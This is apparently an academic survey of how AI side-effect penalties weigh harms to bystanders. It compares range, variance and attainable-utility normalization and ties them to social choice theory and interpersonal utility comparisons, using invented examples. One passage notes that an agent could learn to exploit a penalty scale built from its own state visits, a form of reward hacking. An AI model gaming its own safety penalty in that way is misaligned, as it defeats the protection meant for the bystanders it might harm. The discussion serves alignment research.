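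In 2021 Turner sketched a version for several principals, people who jointly direct an agent. One wants tea and the other coffee. The agent starts out making one cup of each per turn and can switch permanently to two cups of either. If the principals have agreed to weight coffee by θ and tea by 1 − θ, any θ other than one half leads the agent to give up one drink for good. That is a poor result if they may want to renegotiate later, so Turner added a term for what each of them could still attain. He motivated it with a related problem in which the agent learns its true goal with probability p at each step and should maximize

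θu_c + (1 − θ)u_t + p/(1 − p) × (θV_c + (1 − θ)V_t)

Here u_c and u_t are the current rewards from coffee and tea, and V_c and V_t are the attainable utilities.

This formula doesn't normalize the two people's values. With θ = 0.6, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, making both drinks scores about 3.1 per step and making only coffee scores 2.5, so the agent stays able to make both. If the coffee drinker's numbers are multiplied by 20, the scores become 38.6 and 50.7, and the agent gives up tea permanently. Principals can correct for this when they bargain over θ, since each can refuse a bad deal, but bystanders have no part in the bargaining. Turner called the proposal a first attempt, made after less than 20 hours of thought.

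*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents. Several weaker models act as overseers and score each action the agent might take. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a cautious default action. Overman and Bayati describe SCALE but omit it from the penalty because their method keeps adjusting λ, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a good one.

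Adjusting λ can replace a shared denominator, since both scale the whole penalty, but it cannot change how much one overseer counts relative to another. In the coding experiment, the researchers put all ten overseers on a common scale by instructing them to give a score from 1 to 10, then converting it to a range from 0 to 1. If one overseer's scores ran from 0 to 100 instead, they would outweigh the other nine overseers' scores at any λ.

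## Which bystander dominates the penalty

Plan P harms all three bystanders, so it shows most clearly how changing the normalizer shifts the penalty from one person to another. The dominant bystander is the person with the largest normalized loss, which sets the maximin penalty and contributes most to the sum. The table gives each person's loss under plan P and their share of the sum. The figures are calculated from the invented example because no published experiment seems to compare the three normalizations on harm to bystanders.

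| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 40 (83%) | 5 (10%) | 3 (6%) | 48 |
| Range | 0.40 (41%) | 0.50 (51%) | 0.075 (8%) | 0.975 |
| Variance | 1.33 (53%) | 1.00 (40%) | 0.17 (7%) | 2.50 |
| Attainable utility | 0.40 (24%) | 0.50 (30%) | 0.75 (45%) | 1.65 |

Without normalization, Ana dominates the penalty because her values run up to 100 and Ben's stop at 10. Range normalization removes this difference in scale. Plan P lowers Ben's value by half the distance between his best and worst outcomes and Ana's by two fifths of hers, so after normalization Ben's loss adds more to the penalty than Ana's.

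Ana leads again under variance normalization because her bad outcome is rare. Switching from range to variance multiplies a person's loss by their range divided by their standard deviation, which is 3.3 for Ana, 2.2 for Chloe and 2 for Ben, the lowest possible value. If Ana's bad outcome had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1, she and Ben would tie, and at any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 he would lead.

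Chloe's contribution to the penalty goes from smallest to largest under attainable-utility normalization, because it divides her loss of 3 by her baseline of 4 instead of her range of 40. If her baseline had been 40, her loss would have counted as 0.075 and her contribution would have stayed the smallest.

In general, range normalization favours people who could lose most of their range, and variance normalization favours people whose losses are rare in the reference set. Attainable-utility normalization favours people who have little at the baseline.

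A bystander who supplies a large share of one plan's penalty doesn't always influence the agent's choice. Chloe supplies 45 percent of plan P's penalty under attainable-utility normalization, but she has no effect on the choice between Q and R because she loses nothing under either. A bystander who lost the same amount under every plan would add to every penalty without changing the plans' ranking.

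In language-model training, Ichihara and colleagues measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the total reward. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation makes both correlations 0.71. In a worked example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward's variance accounts for about 91 percent of the sum of the variances and covariances. Ana's loss similarly accounts for most of the raw penalty.

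### Exchange rates under the sum rule

Under the sum rule, the normalizers set the exchange rate between bystanders' points. If Ana's normalizer is 100 and Ben's is 10, one of Ben's points counts as much as 10 of Ana's.

| | One of Ben's points, in Ana's points | One of Chloe's points, in Ana's points | Sum rule: Q or R | Maximin rule: Q or R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 1 | 1 | R | R |
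| Range | 10 | 2.5 | Q | R |
| Variance | 6 | 1.7 | R | R |
| Attainable utility | 10 | 25 | Q | R |

Choosing R instead of Q leaves Ana 20 points better off and Ben 3 points worse off. At the range rate, Ben's 3 points are worth 30 of Ana's, so the sum rule picks Q. At the variance rate, they are worth 18, so the rule picks R.

The maximin rule compares the largest loss under each plan. Ana's 40 points are the largest loss under Q, so the rule picks Q only if Ben's 3 points are worth more than 40 of hers. They are worth at most 30 under any of these normalizers, so the rule never picks Q.

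Peitler and Schlag give an example in which people's gains already have a common unit, money, and range normalization overrides it. A company can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Economists often measure the benefit to customers by consumer surplus, which is what customers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. Separate prices give students a surplus of $10,000 and adults $61,250. A single price gives students $2,500 and adults $80,000, which is a larger total.

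Peitler and Schlag then divide each group's surplus by its maximum, the surplus when the price equals the production cost (zero in this example). The students' share falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 under the single price, and the adults' share rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices now score higher, because one dollar of the students' surplus counts as much as about six dollars of the adults'.

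Changing the exchange rate often has no effect until the rate passes a threshold. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues found this in an experiment where two agents need the same key to enter a factory. Each agent loses 1 point per step, and the first agent multiplies the second agent's reward by a caring coefficient.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
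|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

A designer could raise the coefficient from 0.02 to 0.9 without changing what either agent does. A normalizer could therefore be wrong by a factor of 40 and do no harm in one situation, while a much smaller error could reverse the choice in another.

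### Balancing losses under the maximin rule

Under the maximin rule, the agent has no reason to reduce any loss except the largest. With range normalization, Ben's loss determines plan P's penalty, which is 0.50. The penalty would not increase if Ana's loss rose from 40 to 50, or if Chloe lost all 4 of her points, which would count as only 0.10.

The rule can also produce ties that seem wrong. On raw numbers, P and Q have the same largest loss, 40, although P also harms Ben and Chloe. Leximin, a common tie-breaker, compares the second-largest losses next and would pick Q.

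If the agent can trade one person's loss against another's smoothly, it can do better than either Q or R. Suppose it can choose between them at random, with any probabilities it likes. If it picks R with probability t, Ana's expected loss is 40 − 20t and Ben's is 3t. With range normalization, the two normalized losses are equal when

(40 − 20t) / 100 = 3t / 10

which gives t = 0.8. Ana then loses 24 points and Ben loses 2.4, so each has a normalized loss of 0.24. That is lower than the largest loss under R, which is 0.30. The sum rule still picks Q, because every increase in t raises the sum.

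Now suppose the designer doubles Ben's weight. The weighted losses then balance at t = 0.5, where Ana loses 30 points and Ben loses 1.5. Ben's loss falls from a tenth of Ana's to a twentieth, but his loss in points falls by less than half because Ana's loss also rises.

The agent cannot always equalize Ana's and Ben's losses. With variance normalization, Ana's loss stays larger than Ben's even when the agent always picks R, so the maximin rule picks R every time.

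Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, analyses similar arithmetic for gains. The maximin rule divides each person's gain by the most that person could gain, then makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. When the options form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two options is also available, the rule selects the same outcomes as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, in which people's gains are proportional to the most each could have gained.

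Nakamura justifies this for cases where people had equal opportunities and differ only in effort, so those who worked harder deserve more. The justification doesn't apply to bystanders, because when the agent balances losses instead of gains, the person with the larger normalizer bears the larger loss in points.

Nakamura also describes a family of rules between the sum and the maximin rule. Adapted to the losses of two people, the penalty could be

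w × (larger normalized loss) + (1 − w) × (smaller normalized loss)

where w lies between ½ and 1. At w = ½ this ranks plans as the sum rule does, and at w = 1 it is the maximin rule. Chloe loses nothing under Q or R, so the formula applies to Ana and Ben. With range normalization, Q's penalty is 0.4w and R's is 0.2 + 0.1w. The choice switches from Q to R when w passes two thirds.

### Scales for one decision or for every decision

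A designer can calculate normalizers separately for each decision, using only the plans available at that moment, or once for all decisions. MacAskill and colleagues call these the narrow and broad approaches.

Engineers already combine rewards using both per-decision and fixed normalization. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ranking system that scores candidate lists of items on several objectives. For each request, it subtracts the lowest score on an objective and divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest, which is range normalization for a single decision. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead calculates each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on a fixed set of examples, because reward statistics fluctuate sharply early in the training of its medical language model.

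Scaling values separately for each decision hides how much is at stake. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a reward for correctness ranges from −3 to 3, and the training method normalizes it separately for each question. If the model writes only two answers to a question, their normalized scores are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the original scores differed by 1 or by 6.

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. Ana loses 1 point on the first, and Ben loses 5 on the second. If the reference set contains only these two routes, each loss equals that person's whole range, so the routes get the same penalty. With the fixed ranges of 100 for Ana and 10 for Ben, Ana's loss counts as 0.01 and Ben's as 0.50. MacAskill and colleagues consider this their most important reason for preferring a fixed scale, because some decisions matter more to one side than to the other.

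### Adding a plan that nobody wants

Setting scales for a single decision also lets an irrelevant plan change the result. Suppose Ana and Ben have new values for two plans, A and B, and doing nothing would leave each of them at the higher of their own two values.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's value | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben's value | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With only A and B in the reference set, Ana's and Ben's values each have a range of 2. Plan A lowers Ben's value by his whole range and plan B lowers Ana's by hers, so each plan has a penalty of 1.

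Adding plan C, which is worse than B for both people, increases Ana's range from 2 to 10 and leaves Ben's at 2. The penalty for B falls to 2/10 = 0.2 and the penalty for A stays at 1, so the agent chooses B. If Ana's caring coefficient had been slightly larger from the start, such as 1.1, the agent would have chosen A before C was added and B afterwards.

Variance normalization gives the same result. Without C, A and B both have a penalty of 2, but adding C to the reference set changes A's penalty to 2.45 and B's to 0.46. Attainable-utility normalization has no reference set, so C doesn't affect it. It divides by the baselines of 10 and 2, which favours B even without C.

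Peitler and Schlag argue that some dependence on the available options is reasonable. They use Amartya Sen's example of someone at a dinner table who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. To limit the dependence, they propose an axiom that adding an option makes no difference if its value to each person falls within the range of that person's values for the other options. The axiom doesn't apply to Plan C, because Ana values it at 0 and the earlier options at 8 and 10.

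A fixed scale prevents C's arrival from changing the choice, but the choice between two plans still depends on how people value other outcomes, which violates Arrow's independence condition. Dhillon and Mertens accept this because they think comparisons with other options show how strongly a person prefers one thing to another.

Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, offer another way to neutralize plan C that also answers Arrow's objection to the zero-one rule. They calculate each person's range using only undominated options, which form the Pareto frontier. An option is dominated if another option, or a gamble over other options, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Plan B dominates plan C, so Ana's range stays at 2 and the tie remains.

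This method has a problem in a side-effect penalty if doing nothing counts as an option. In the main example, no plan improves on the baseline for anyone, so doing nothing dominates P, Q and R. It is then the only point on the frontier, so everyone's range is zero. Gonczarowski and Segev exclude cases where someone is indifferent among all the undominated options, so their method doesn't cover this one.

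A designer could exclude the option of doing nothing and compare only plans that finish the task. P would drop out because Q and R both dominate it. Ana's range would be 20 and Ben's 3, and the sum rule would give Q and R the same penalty, 2. Undominated options can also change the ranking. If plan C were worth 3 to Ben instead of 1, it would be on the frontier, and B would again rank above A.

### Cycles

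The preferences of a single person who maximizes expected utility never go round in a circle. Those of an agent that rescales everyone's values for each decision can, as the earlier majority-vote example showed. With the unequal weights that MacAskill and colleagues use in their proof, the example becomes:

| | Weight | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bystander | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
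| Second bystander | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third bystander | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When the agent compares two options at a time, Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4.

The proof assumes exactly two options, but an agent with a side-effect penalty can usually do nothing as well. One might hope that including this third option would keep the scales steady. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 2 to everyone but leaves the task unfinished. With range normalization, the weighted penalties are:

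| Choice | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 0.70 and 0.50 | Y |
| Y or Z | 0.70 and 0.45 | Z |
| Z or X | 0.60 and 0.55 | X |

The cycle remains, so a robot that rearranged a shared workshop every night could go from X to Y to Z and back to X, and each move would look like an improvement. With a fixed range of 2 for everyone instead, the penalties are 0.55 for X, 0.50 for Y and 0.45 for Z in every choice, so the robot would always choose Z.

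MacAskill and colleagues treat cycles as a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to reject scales for one decision. An agent that makes only one decision will never go around the cycle, but whoever chooses which two options to offer can still steer it.

### Who controls the reference set

A fixed scale requires someone to decide which outcomes belong in the reference set and how much weight each gets. Small changes in the weights can change the result. With variance normalization, raising the weight of Ana's bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.13 makes the sum rule switch from R to Q.

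The simplest way to choose the weights is to use how often the agent visits each state, but then the agent's actions affect the scale. If a robot has often left Ana in her bad state, that state has a larger weight, so her standard deviation is higher and the penalty for harming her again is lower. A robot trained to minimize penalties over a long period could learn to exploit this. Freezing the statistics before training, as *Quark Medical Alignment* does, prevents this.

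Another approach, used by Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, takes every policy the agent could follow and represents each by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. The possible policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and a designer can give equal weight to equal volumes of it. Alamdari and colleagues also apply range normalization to each person's total reward.

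They show that the distribution of a person's total reward has a single peak when policies are weighted in this way, which rules out values like Ben's, with half at the top and half at the bottom. A single-peaked distribution has a standard deviation of at most one third of its range, so with variance normalization a fall from best to worst would count as at least 3, compared with 2 for Ben in the main example.

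The agent can't change these weights by favouring some policies over others, but the designer can change them by redescribing the world. Listing ten ways to block Ana's door and one way to block Ben's would give more weight to policies that block Ana's. Fitting the robot with a saw can also change the weights, because it adds policies that injure people. Those policies can widen everyone's range, making ordinary losses count for less, even if the robot never uses the saw.

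MacAskill and colleagues prefer a fixed prior, a set of probabilities assigned before any evidence, which neither the agent's later actions nor newly proposed plans can change. They admit that a scale based on this prior is hard to use, because one has to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options. They accept this difficulty because they want a standard for what is right, which they treat as separate from a practical decision procedure, but a robot needs both.

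The designer would have to write down the prior, and could choose one that favours a particular bystander. Peitler and Schlag make this criticism of an economic model that takes the set of relevant outcomes as given, warning that without further restrictions a planner could "justify nearly any decision by handpicking the relevant set".

Bystanders can also influence the result, even when nobody can alter the reference set. If Ben knows that the agent learns from his behaviour, he could act as though plan R were as bad for him as his worst outcome. His normalized loss under R would then rise from 0.30 to 1, and the maximin rule with range normalization would switch from R to Q.

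## The comparisons between people that each scale assumes

An agent that counts one of Ben's points as 10 of Ana's treats a one-point change in his life as equal to a 10-point change in hers. We can't tell from the two learned value functions whether that is right. Every normalizer therefore adds a claim about how changes in different people's lives compare, which we can state and test on cases.

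### Units, levels and zeros

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as whether Ana is better off than Ben, from comparisons of differences, such as whether Ana would lose more than Ben. Most everyday comparisons are of differences. For example, someone with a spare concert ticket can consider which friend would enjoy the concert most without knowing which friend is happiest.

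A penalty on losses only requires comparing one person's difference in value with another's. Adding a constant to a person's values doesn't change their losses. Multiplying everyone's values by the same number scales the sum of losses and the largest loss equally, so the plans keep their order. Only multipliers that differ between people can change that order.

Rawls's version of maximin favours the plan under which the worst-off person ends up best off. Adding 1,000 to Chloe's values could change who is worst off, so the rule needs comparable levels, but it does not need a common unit. Suppose one person's value falls from 100 to 81 and another's from 16 to 4. If we replace every number with its square root, the values fall from 10 to 9 and from 4 to 2. The second person is worse off on both scales, but the first loses more on the original scale (19 against 12) and less on the new one (1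 against 2).

| Rule | Changes that never alter its ranking of plans | What people's scales must share |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of losses | One multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | A unit |
| Smallest maximum loss | One multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | A unit |
| Highest minimum welfare | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Levels |

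*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) adds comparisons with a meaningful zero, such as a dividing line between pleasure and pain. Attainable-utility normalization also depends on a zero, the point at which a person has nothing.

When value functions come from choices between gambles, anyone who can compare people's levels of well-being can also compare their gains and losses. If Ana and Ben are equally well off at their best and equally well off at their worst, the gap between best and worst must be the same for both. But the gaps could also be equal if Ana were better off than Ben at both ends. Range normalization in a loss penalty assumes only that the gaps are equal, so a designer can use it without claiming that Ana at her worst is as badly off as Ben at his.

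### Why the agent cannot avoid comparing people

One might hope to rank plans fairly without comparing people at all. Arrow's theorem rules this out when there are at least three options and the only information is how each person ranks them. In List's statement, the theorem has four conditions:

- The method works for every possible combination of value functions.
- If everyone is better off under one plan than another, the method prefers it.
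- The ranking of two plans depends only on people's values for those two plans.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

No method can meet all four. Value functions learned from gambles show not only how a person ranks outcomes but also how large one gain is relative to another for that same person. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this extra information doesn't help without comparisons between people. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof, which works as follows for plans Q and R.

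Ana's value is 60 under Q and 80 under R, and Ben's is 10 under Q and 7 under R. By the third condition, the agent may use only these numbers (and Chloe's, which are 4 under both). Without comparisons between people, we may also rescale each person's function separately, and the ranking of the plans must stay the same. Subtracting 60 from Ana's values and dividing by 20 turns them into 0 and 1. Subtracting 7 from Ben's and multiplying by 1,000/3 turns them into 1,000 and 0. In general, multiplying by a and adding x′ − ax, where

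a = (y′ − x′) / (y − x)

turns any two values x and y into any other two, x′ and y′, in the same order. The sizes of the gaps therefore carry no information. All that remains is that Ana prefers R and Ben prefers Q, which returns us to Arrow's theorem. If the method is also continuous, it must be a dictatorship: the agent picks one bystander and ranks all plans as that person does.

Normalization avoids the conflict by breaking the third condition. It still gives the same answer whatever units the agent has learned, makes nobody a dictator, and respects unanimous preferences as long as no plan lifts anyone above the baseline. But its divisors depend on outcomes other than Q and R, so the sum rule could switch from Q to R when Ben's range tripled, even though everyone's values for the two plans had not changed. Adding an unwanted plan caused reversals for the same reason.

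List shows that some method meets all four conditions whenever levels, units or a zero line can be compared between people. A designer who wants to keep the third condition therefore needs a comparison that doesn't depend on which other outcomes are in the reference set.

### The equation behind each normalizer

Each normalizer sets some quantity equal for everyone. For the three bystanders, the equations are:

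| Normalizer | What it treats as equal for everyone | In points |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The step from worst outcome to best | 100 of Ana's = 10 of Ben's = 40 of Chloe's |
| Variance | The typical distance of an outcome from the average | 30 of Ana's = 5 of Ben's = 18 of Chloe's |
| Attainable utility | Everything the person has at the baseline | 100 of Ana's = 10 of Ben's = 4 of Chloe's |
| Standard mild action | Ten minutes of vacuum-cleaner noise | 1 of Ana's = 0.5 of Ben's = 0.1 of Chloe's |

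The rows give four different exchange rates between Chloe's points and Ana's, so if there is a true rate, at most one row is correct.

List describes a general form for such equations, in which a switch from one state to another brings everyone the same gain. His example is a switch from a bundle of goods that leaves people deprived to one that leaves them satisfied. The two states may be different for each person. Range normalization and the standard action both have this form, so an observer can picture the two states and ask whether the gain is the same for everyone. Variance normalization is harder to check by imagining anyone's situation, because it equates averages over a whole reference set.

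### A fatal exposure and a noisy afternoon

Suppose a robot can strip a floor with a solvent or a sander. The solvent has a 10 percent chance of killing Eva, who has severe asthma. The sander's noise is certain to spoil her neighbour Frank's afternoon. Eva cares only about surviving, and Frank only about avoiding the noise. In the reference set of 100 equally weighted outcomes, Eva dies in one and Frank hears the noise in 50. These figures are invented, like those for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

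The death and the noise count for as much as the crushing and the drilling did at the building site, which was 1 each under range normalization and about 10 and 2 under variance normalization. But because the death is now only a risk, range normalization gives the solvent a penalty of 0.10 and the sander 1. The robot therefore uses the solvent, and would do so at any risk to Eva short of certain death. Under variance normalization, it switches to the sander only when her risk exceeds about 20 percent.

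Attainable-utility normalization does better if each value function covers the rest of the person's life and a value of 0 means being dead. Eva then stands to lose everything, while Frank stands to lose one afternoon out of thousands. But if the robot has modelled only how much quiet Frank can expect today, the noise eliminates all of that quiet, and his loss counts as 1 again.

Using ten minutes of noise as the standard action also gives a sensible result. Frank's afternoon counts as a few dozen units, while Eva would presumably accept thousands of such interruptions to stay alive. A whiff of solvent would be a bad standard action. If a whiff gives Eva an asthma attack a hundredth as bad for her as death, a 10 percent risk of death counts as 10 whiffs. Frank barely notices a whiff, so his afternoon might count as 1,000. The robot would then spare Frank instead of Eva, because her vulnerability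 to the solvent that could kill her makes her risk count as fewer whiffs.

As at the building site, range normalization also gives a sensible answer if the reference set is widened, here to include Frank's death as well as Eva's. If Frank would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying to avoid the noise, and death is the worst outcome for both, his noise counts as 0.00001 and Eva's risk as 0.10. The scale now assumes that death is about as bad for Eva as for Frank. That may not be exactly true, but it is far more believable than assuming that her death is as bad for her as a spoiled afternoon is for him.

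### Mild, extreme and adapted preferences

Grace has the same wants as Ana, but everything matters to her only a tenth as much. Her range, standard deviation, baseline value, dislike of noise and losses are all a tenth of Ana's, so all four normalizers treat her exactly like Ana. They would do the same for someone to whom everything mattered ten times as much. The normalizers cancel arbitrary multipliers, but in doing so they also cancel real differences in strength of feeling. List quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that one mind's susceptibility "may, for what we know, be a thousand times greater" than another's and that nobody could discover the difference.

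The four methods can give different results when someone has weak preferences about only some things. Suppose Grace values her life as a whole at 1,000 but hardly minds which reference outcome occurs, so her values are 1,000 in half of them and 999 in the rest. Losing that one point counts as 1 under range normalization and 2 under variance normalization, and Ben's fall from 10 to 0 counts the same under those two methods. Grace's loss counts as only 0.001 under attainable-utility normalization.

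Normalization can preserve extreme preferences even when the reference set is well chosen. Suppose Hugo would accept a 10 percent risk of death to avoid a scratch on his car. If death is everyone's worst outcome, the scratch counts as 0.10, so the robot's penalty is the same for scratching his car as for exposing Eva to a 10 percent risk of death. Attainable-utility normalization gives the same result if being dead has a value of 0. The cap of 1 prevents damage to Hugo's car from outweighing a certain death, but within that limit, neither method corrects for how extreme his preferences are.

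Iris has been housebound for years and no longer wants to go out. If a robot blocks her ramp, her learned loss is 0, which stays 0 under any normalizer. If years of deprivation have only weakened her wish to go out, the result depends on how her other wants changed. If they all weakened by the same factor, normalization restores their full weight. If she has stopped caring about the best outcomes but still cares about ordinary ones, her range shrinks, and range normalization gives more protection to what she still wants. Attainable-utility normalization favours her only if the agent learns a low baseline for her, and someone who has accepted her situation may have a high one.

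### Fact, fairness or convention

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes three possible purposes of a normalization without choosing among them. It may state how people's gains and losses really compare. It may be a rule for treating people fairly, even where the real comparison differs from the one the rule uses. Or, if there is no real comparison, it may put people on a common scale so that they can reach an equitable agreement.

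As a statement of fact, the narrow version of range normalization is wrong about Eva and Frank, because death is worse for Eva than noise is for Frank. With a wider reference set, it becomes a rough estimate, which the designer should revise when better evidence arrives, such as Eva's medical record.

If normalization is a rule of fairness, a designer can accept that Eva has more to lose and still not give her more weight. The worry about utility monsters supports this rule for Hugo but hardly for Eva. A single divisor reduces both stakes in the same way, so a designer who wants to restrain Hugo and protect Eva needs another test for which strong preferences deserve their weight.

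As a convention, normalization resembles range voting, in which every voter scores the options on the same fixed scale. List argues that conventions don't have to be arbitrary, using an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. If speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no evidence about their speech could settle which. Translators still choose a meaning, guided by simplicity and settled practice. List argues that we can choose between rival comparisons of people in a similar way, by agreeing that certain states of life count as equally good or bad for everyone.

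On this view, nobody could prove that Eva's death is worse than Frank's noise. But List notes that people sometimes start from a comparison they are inclined to make and adjust the value functions to fit it. A convention is poor if it contradicts comparisons almost everyone makes, so the asthma case counts against narrow range normalization under all three interpretations.

### Equal concern and equal influence

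The main argument for dividing by a measure of spread is the principle of equal say. Applied to bystanders, it runs:

1. The agent should be impartial between bystanders.
2. To be impartial, it must give each bystander equal influence over what it does.
3. A bystander's influence depends on how widely their values are spread, on the agent's scale, over the decisions it might face.
4. So the agent should choose a scale on which everyone's values have the same spread.

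The formal proofs in favour of the standard deviation concern which measure of spread to use, and take the second premise for granted.

MacAskill and colleagues motivate the principle with two moral theories about population. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. If we put them on one scale by assuming they agree about worlds with a single person, the stakes in a world of billions are so large for the total theory that it decides almost everything, even if we have much more confidence in the average theory. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory decides almost everything. Matching two scales at one badly chosen point gives control to one side, as the whiff of solvent gave it to Frank.

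The example shows that influence can be badly lopsided, but not that it should be equal. Equal concern for Eva and Frank means that the same harm counts the same whichever of them suffers it. If Eva faces a much greater harm, equal concern gives her more influence over the choice of tool. Giving them equal influence in that case would mean magnifying Frank's small harms until they match her large ones.

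One defense is that influence only has to be equal across all decisions together, as it is on a fixed scale. Eva could then prevail on the solvent and Frank on other decisions. This defense works only if the reference set covers enough of each person's life for equal totals to be plausible. If noise is the worst thing that happens to Frank in the set, it still receives his whole share of influence.

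Equal influence is more convincing as a default for an agent that knows nothing about who has more at stake. Citizens likewise get one vote each, however much an election matters to them, partly because nobody trusts an official to judge whose interests are greater. A designer who similarly distrusts the agent's estimates has a reason to limit how much they can change anyone's weight. But relying on Eva's diagnosis doesn't require much trust in the agent. The comparison with voting also fits her case poorly, because voters are claiming a share in power and she is claiming that the robot should not kill her.

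MacAskill and colleagues themselves raise the related objection that some theories may have higher stakes than others. An agent can be unfair to a person, even if not to a theory, so the first premise is stronger for bystanders. But the same point weakens the second premise, because ignoring the size of someone's loss is one way to be unfair to them. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

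### Robbins's doubt and Harsanyi's exchange of positions

All of these objections assume that someone can compare Eva's death with Frank's noise. Robbins argued in 1932 that observation cannot support such judgments, because nobody can measure what goes on in another mind: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." He did not say that people should stop making comparisons, and he later described his own as more like value judgments than statements of verifiable fact. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997, first published in 1938), Robbins calls the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". They are substantial for an agent with a side-effect penalty, because the comparison decides whether it takes plan Q or plan R.

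Harsanyi replies that philosophers and economists have greatly exaggerated the difficulty, at least for ordinary pleasures and calamities. We often misjudge how others feel, but that doesn't make our judgments meaningless. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparison, using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. Another possible defence appeals to human evolution. *Intraspecific economics* argues that the traditional version of this defence fails and looks instead to the joint evolution of genes, culture and technology.

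Harsanyi's own method is an imagined exchange of positions. To judge how bad the fumes are for Eva, Frank should imagine being in her position with her lungs, her history and her tastes, rather than his own. In symbols,

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the position person i is in and Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that explain why i's utility function differs from other people's. Since R contains everything that makes people respond differently, the function V is the same for everyone. We know V only roughly, and Harsanyi expects serious errors about people from very different cultures. He also allows that some comparisons may be impossible, such as how much admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it.

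An agent could try to learn V from many people's choices, with a description of each person as one of its inputs. The trouble is that each person chooses only between positions they would occupy as themselves. For any positive k(R) and any m(R), the function

V′(A, R) = k(R) · V(A, R) + m(R)

predicts exactly the same choices between gambles. The agent could double everyone's stakes in one group, halve them in another, and fit the data equally well. Pooling people's choices therefore doesn't reveal the exchange rate between them.

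Harsanyi answered this sort of doubt in 1955, in a passage that List quotes. He argued that if two people behave and express themselves alike in every relevant way, assuming a hidden difference in their feelings is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". That is a good reason to set k equal for two people who are alike, but it helps less with Eva and Frank, who respond differently to the same fumes and want different things.

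*Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* points out that an observer who imagines being another person may be unable to take on some characteristic of that person without becoming someone else. More data wouldn't remove this limit. The paper proposes that observers rely on sympathy instead, meaning care for the other person. Greaves (2018) argues that preferences over being different people are easier to make sense of than critics suppose, but that they still don't rescue the theory that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Depending on the details, an account based on these preferences contradicts ordinary versions of that theory, yields too few comparisons, or commits its supporters to other claims that are hard to accept.

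### Hausman on the zero-one rule

Hausman's 1995 paper makes the strongest case that range normalization, also called the zero-one rule, is a factual comparison of how well people's preferences are satisfied. It uses that case to argue that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences. In Weintraub's account, the argument has three theses: the zero-one rule is the only way to make such comparisons between people, the rule is unfair, and a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons.

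The argument for the rule relies on a view of welfare rather than on fairness. Someone at the top of their own ranking has everything they prefer, and someone at the bottom has none of it. If we say that Eva's worst outcome is worse for her than Frank's is for him, we must be thinking of something other than satisfied preferences, such as pain. So if welfare consists only of satisfied preferences, two people at the bottom of their own rankings are equally badly off.

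Hausman requires that a person's utility function have both a top and a bottom, and that the scale cover everything the person has ever conceived of. A designer's list of ten outcomes doesn't qualify, nor do the options in a single decision. Frank can certainly conceive of dying, so Hausman's version would not equate his noisy afternoon with Eva's death. But it makes welfare depend on imagination, because someone who can picture great bliss has a longer scale, and an ordinary loss takes up less of it.

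MacAskill and colleagues reply that the zero-one rule is clearly not the only method, since variance normalization is another. This doesn't quite answer Hausman's argument. Under variance normalization, a fall from best to worst counts for more for Ana than for Ben, and Hausman could ask why, when both have lost everything they wanted. Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the first thesis fails, and that the third thesis, if correct, would also undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people.

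Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, accepts that the zero-one rule follows if only choices matter, but thinks this shows that choices aren't enough. If John is depressed even at his best option while someone else is happy at theirs, the two are still equally well off under the rule. A defender who replied that nobody could be depressed with what they most prefer would be making a claim about mental states, which the choice-based approach was supposed to do without.

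If Sevilla is right, a robot that has learned bystanders' preferences perfectly and scaled them by Hausman's rule can still misjudge how much it harms those bystanders, as in the example of Iris's blocked ramp.

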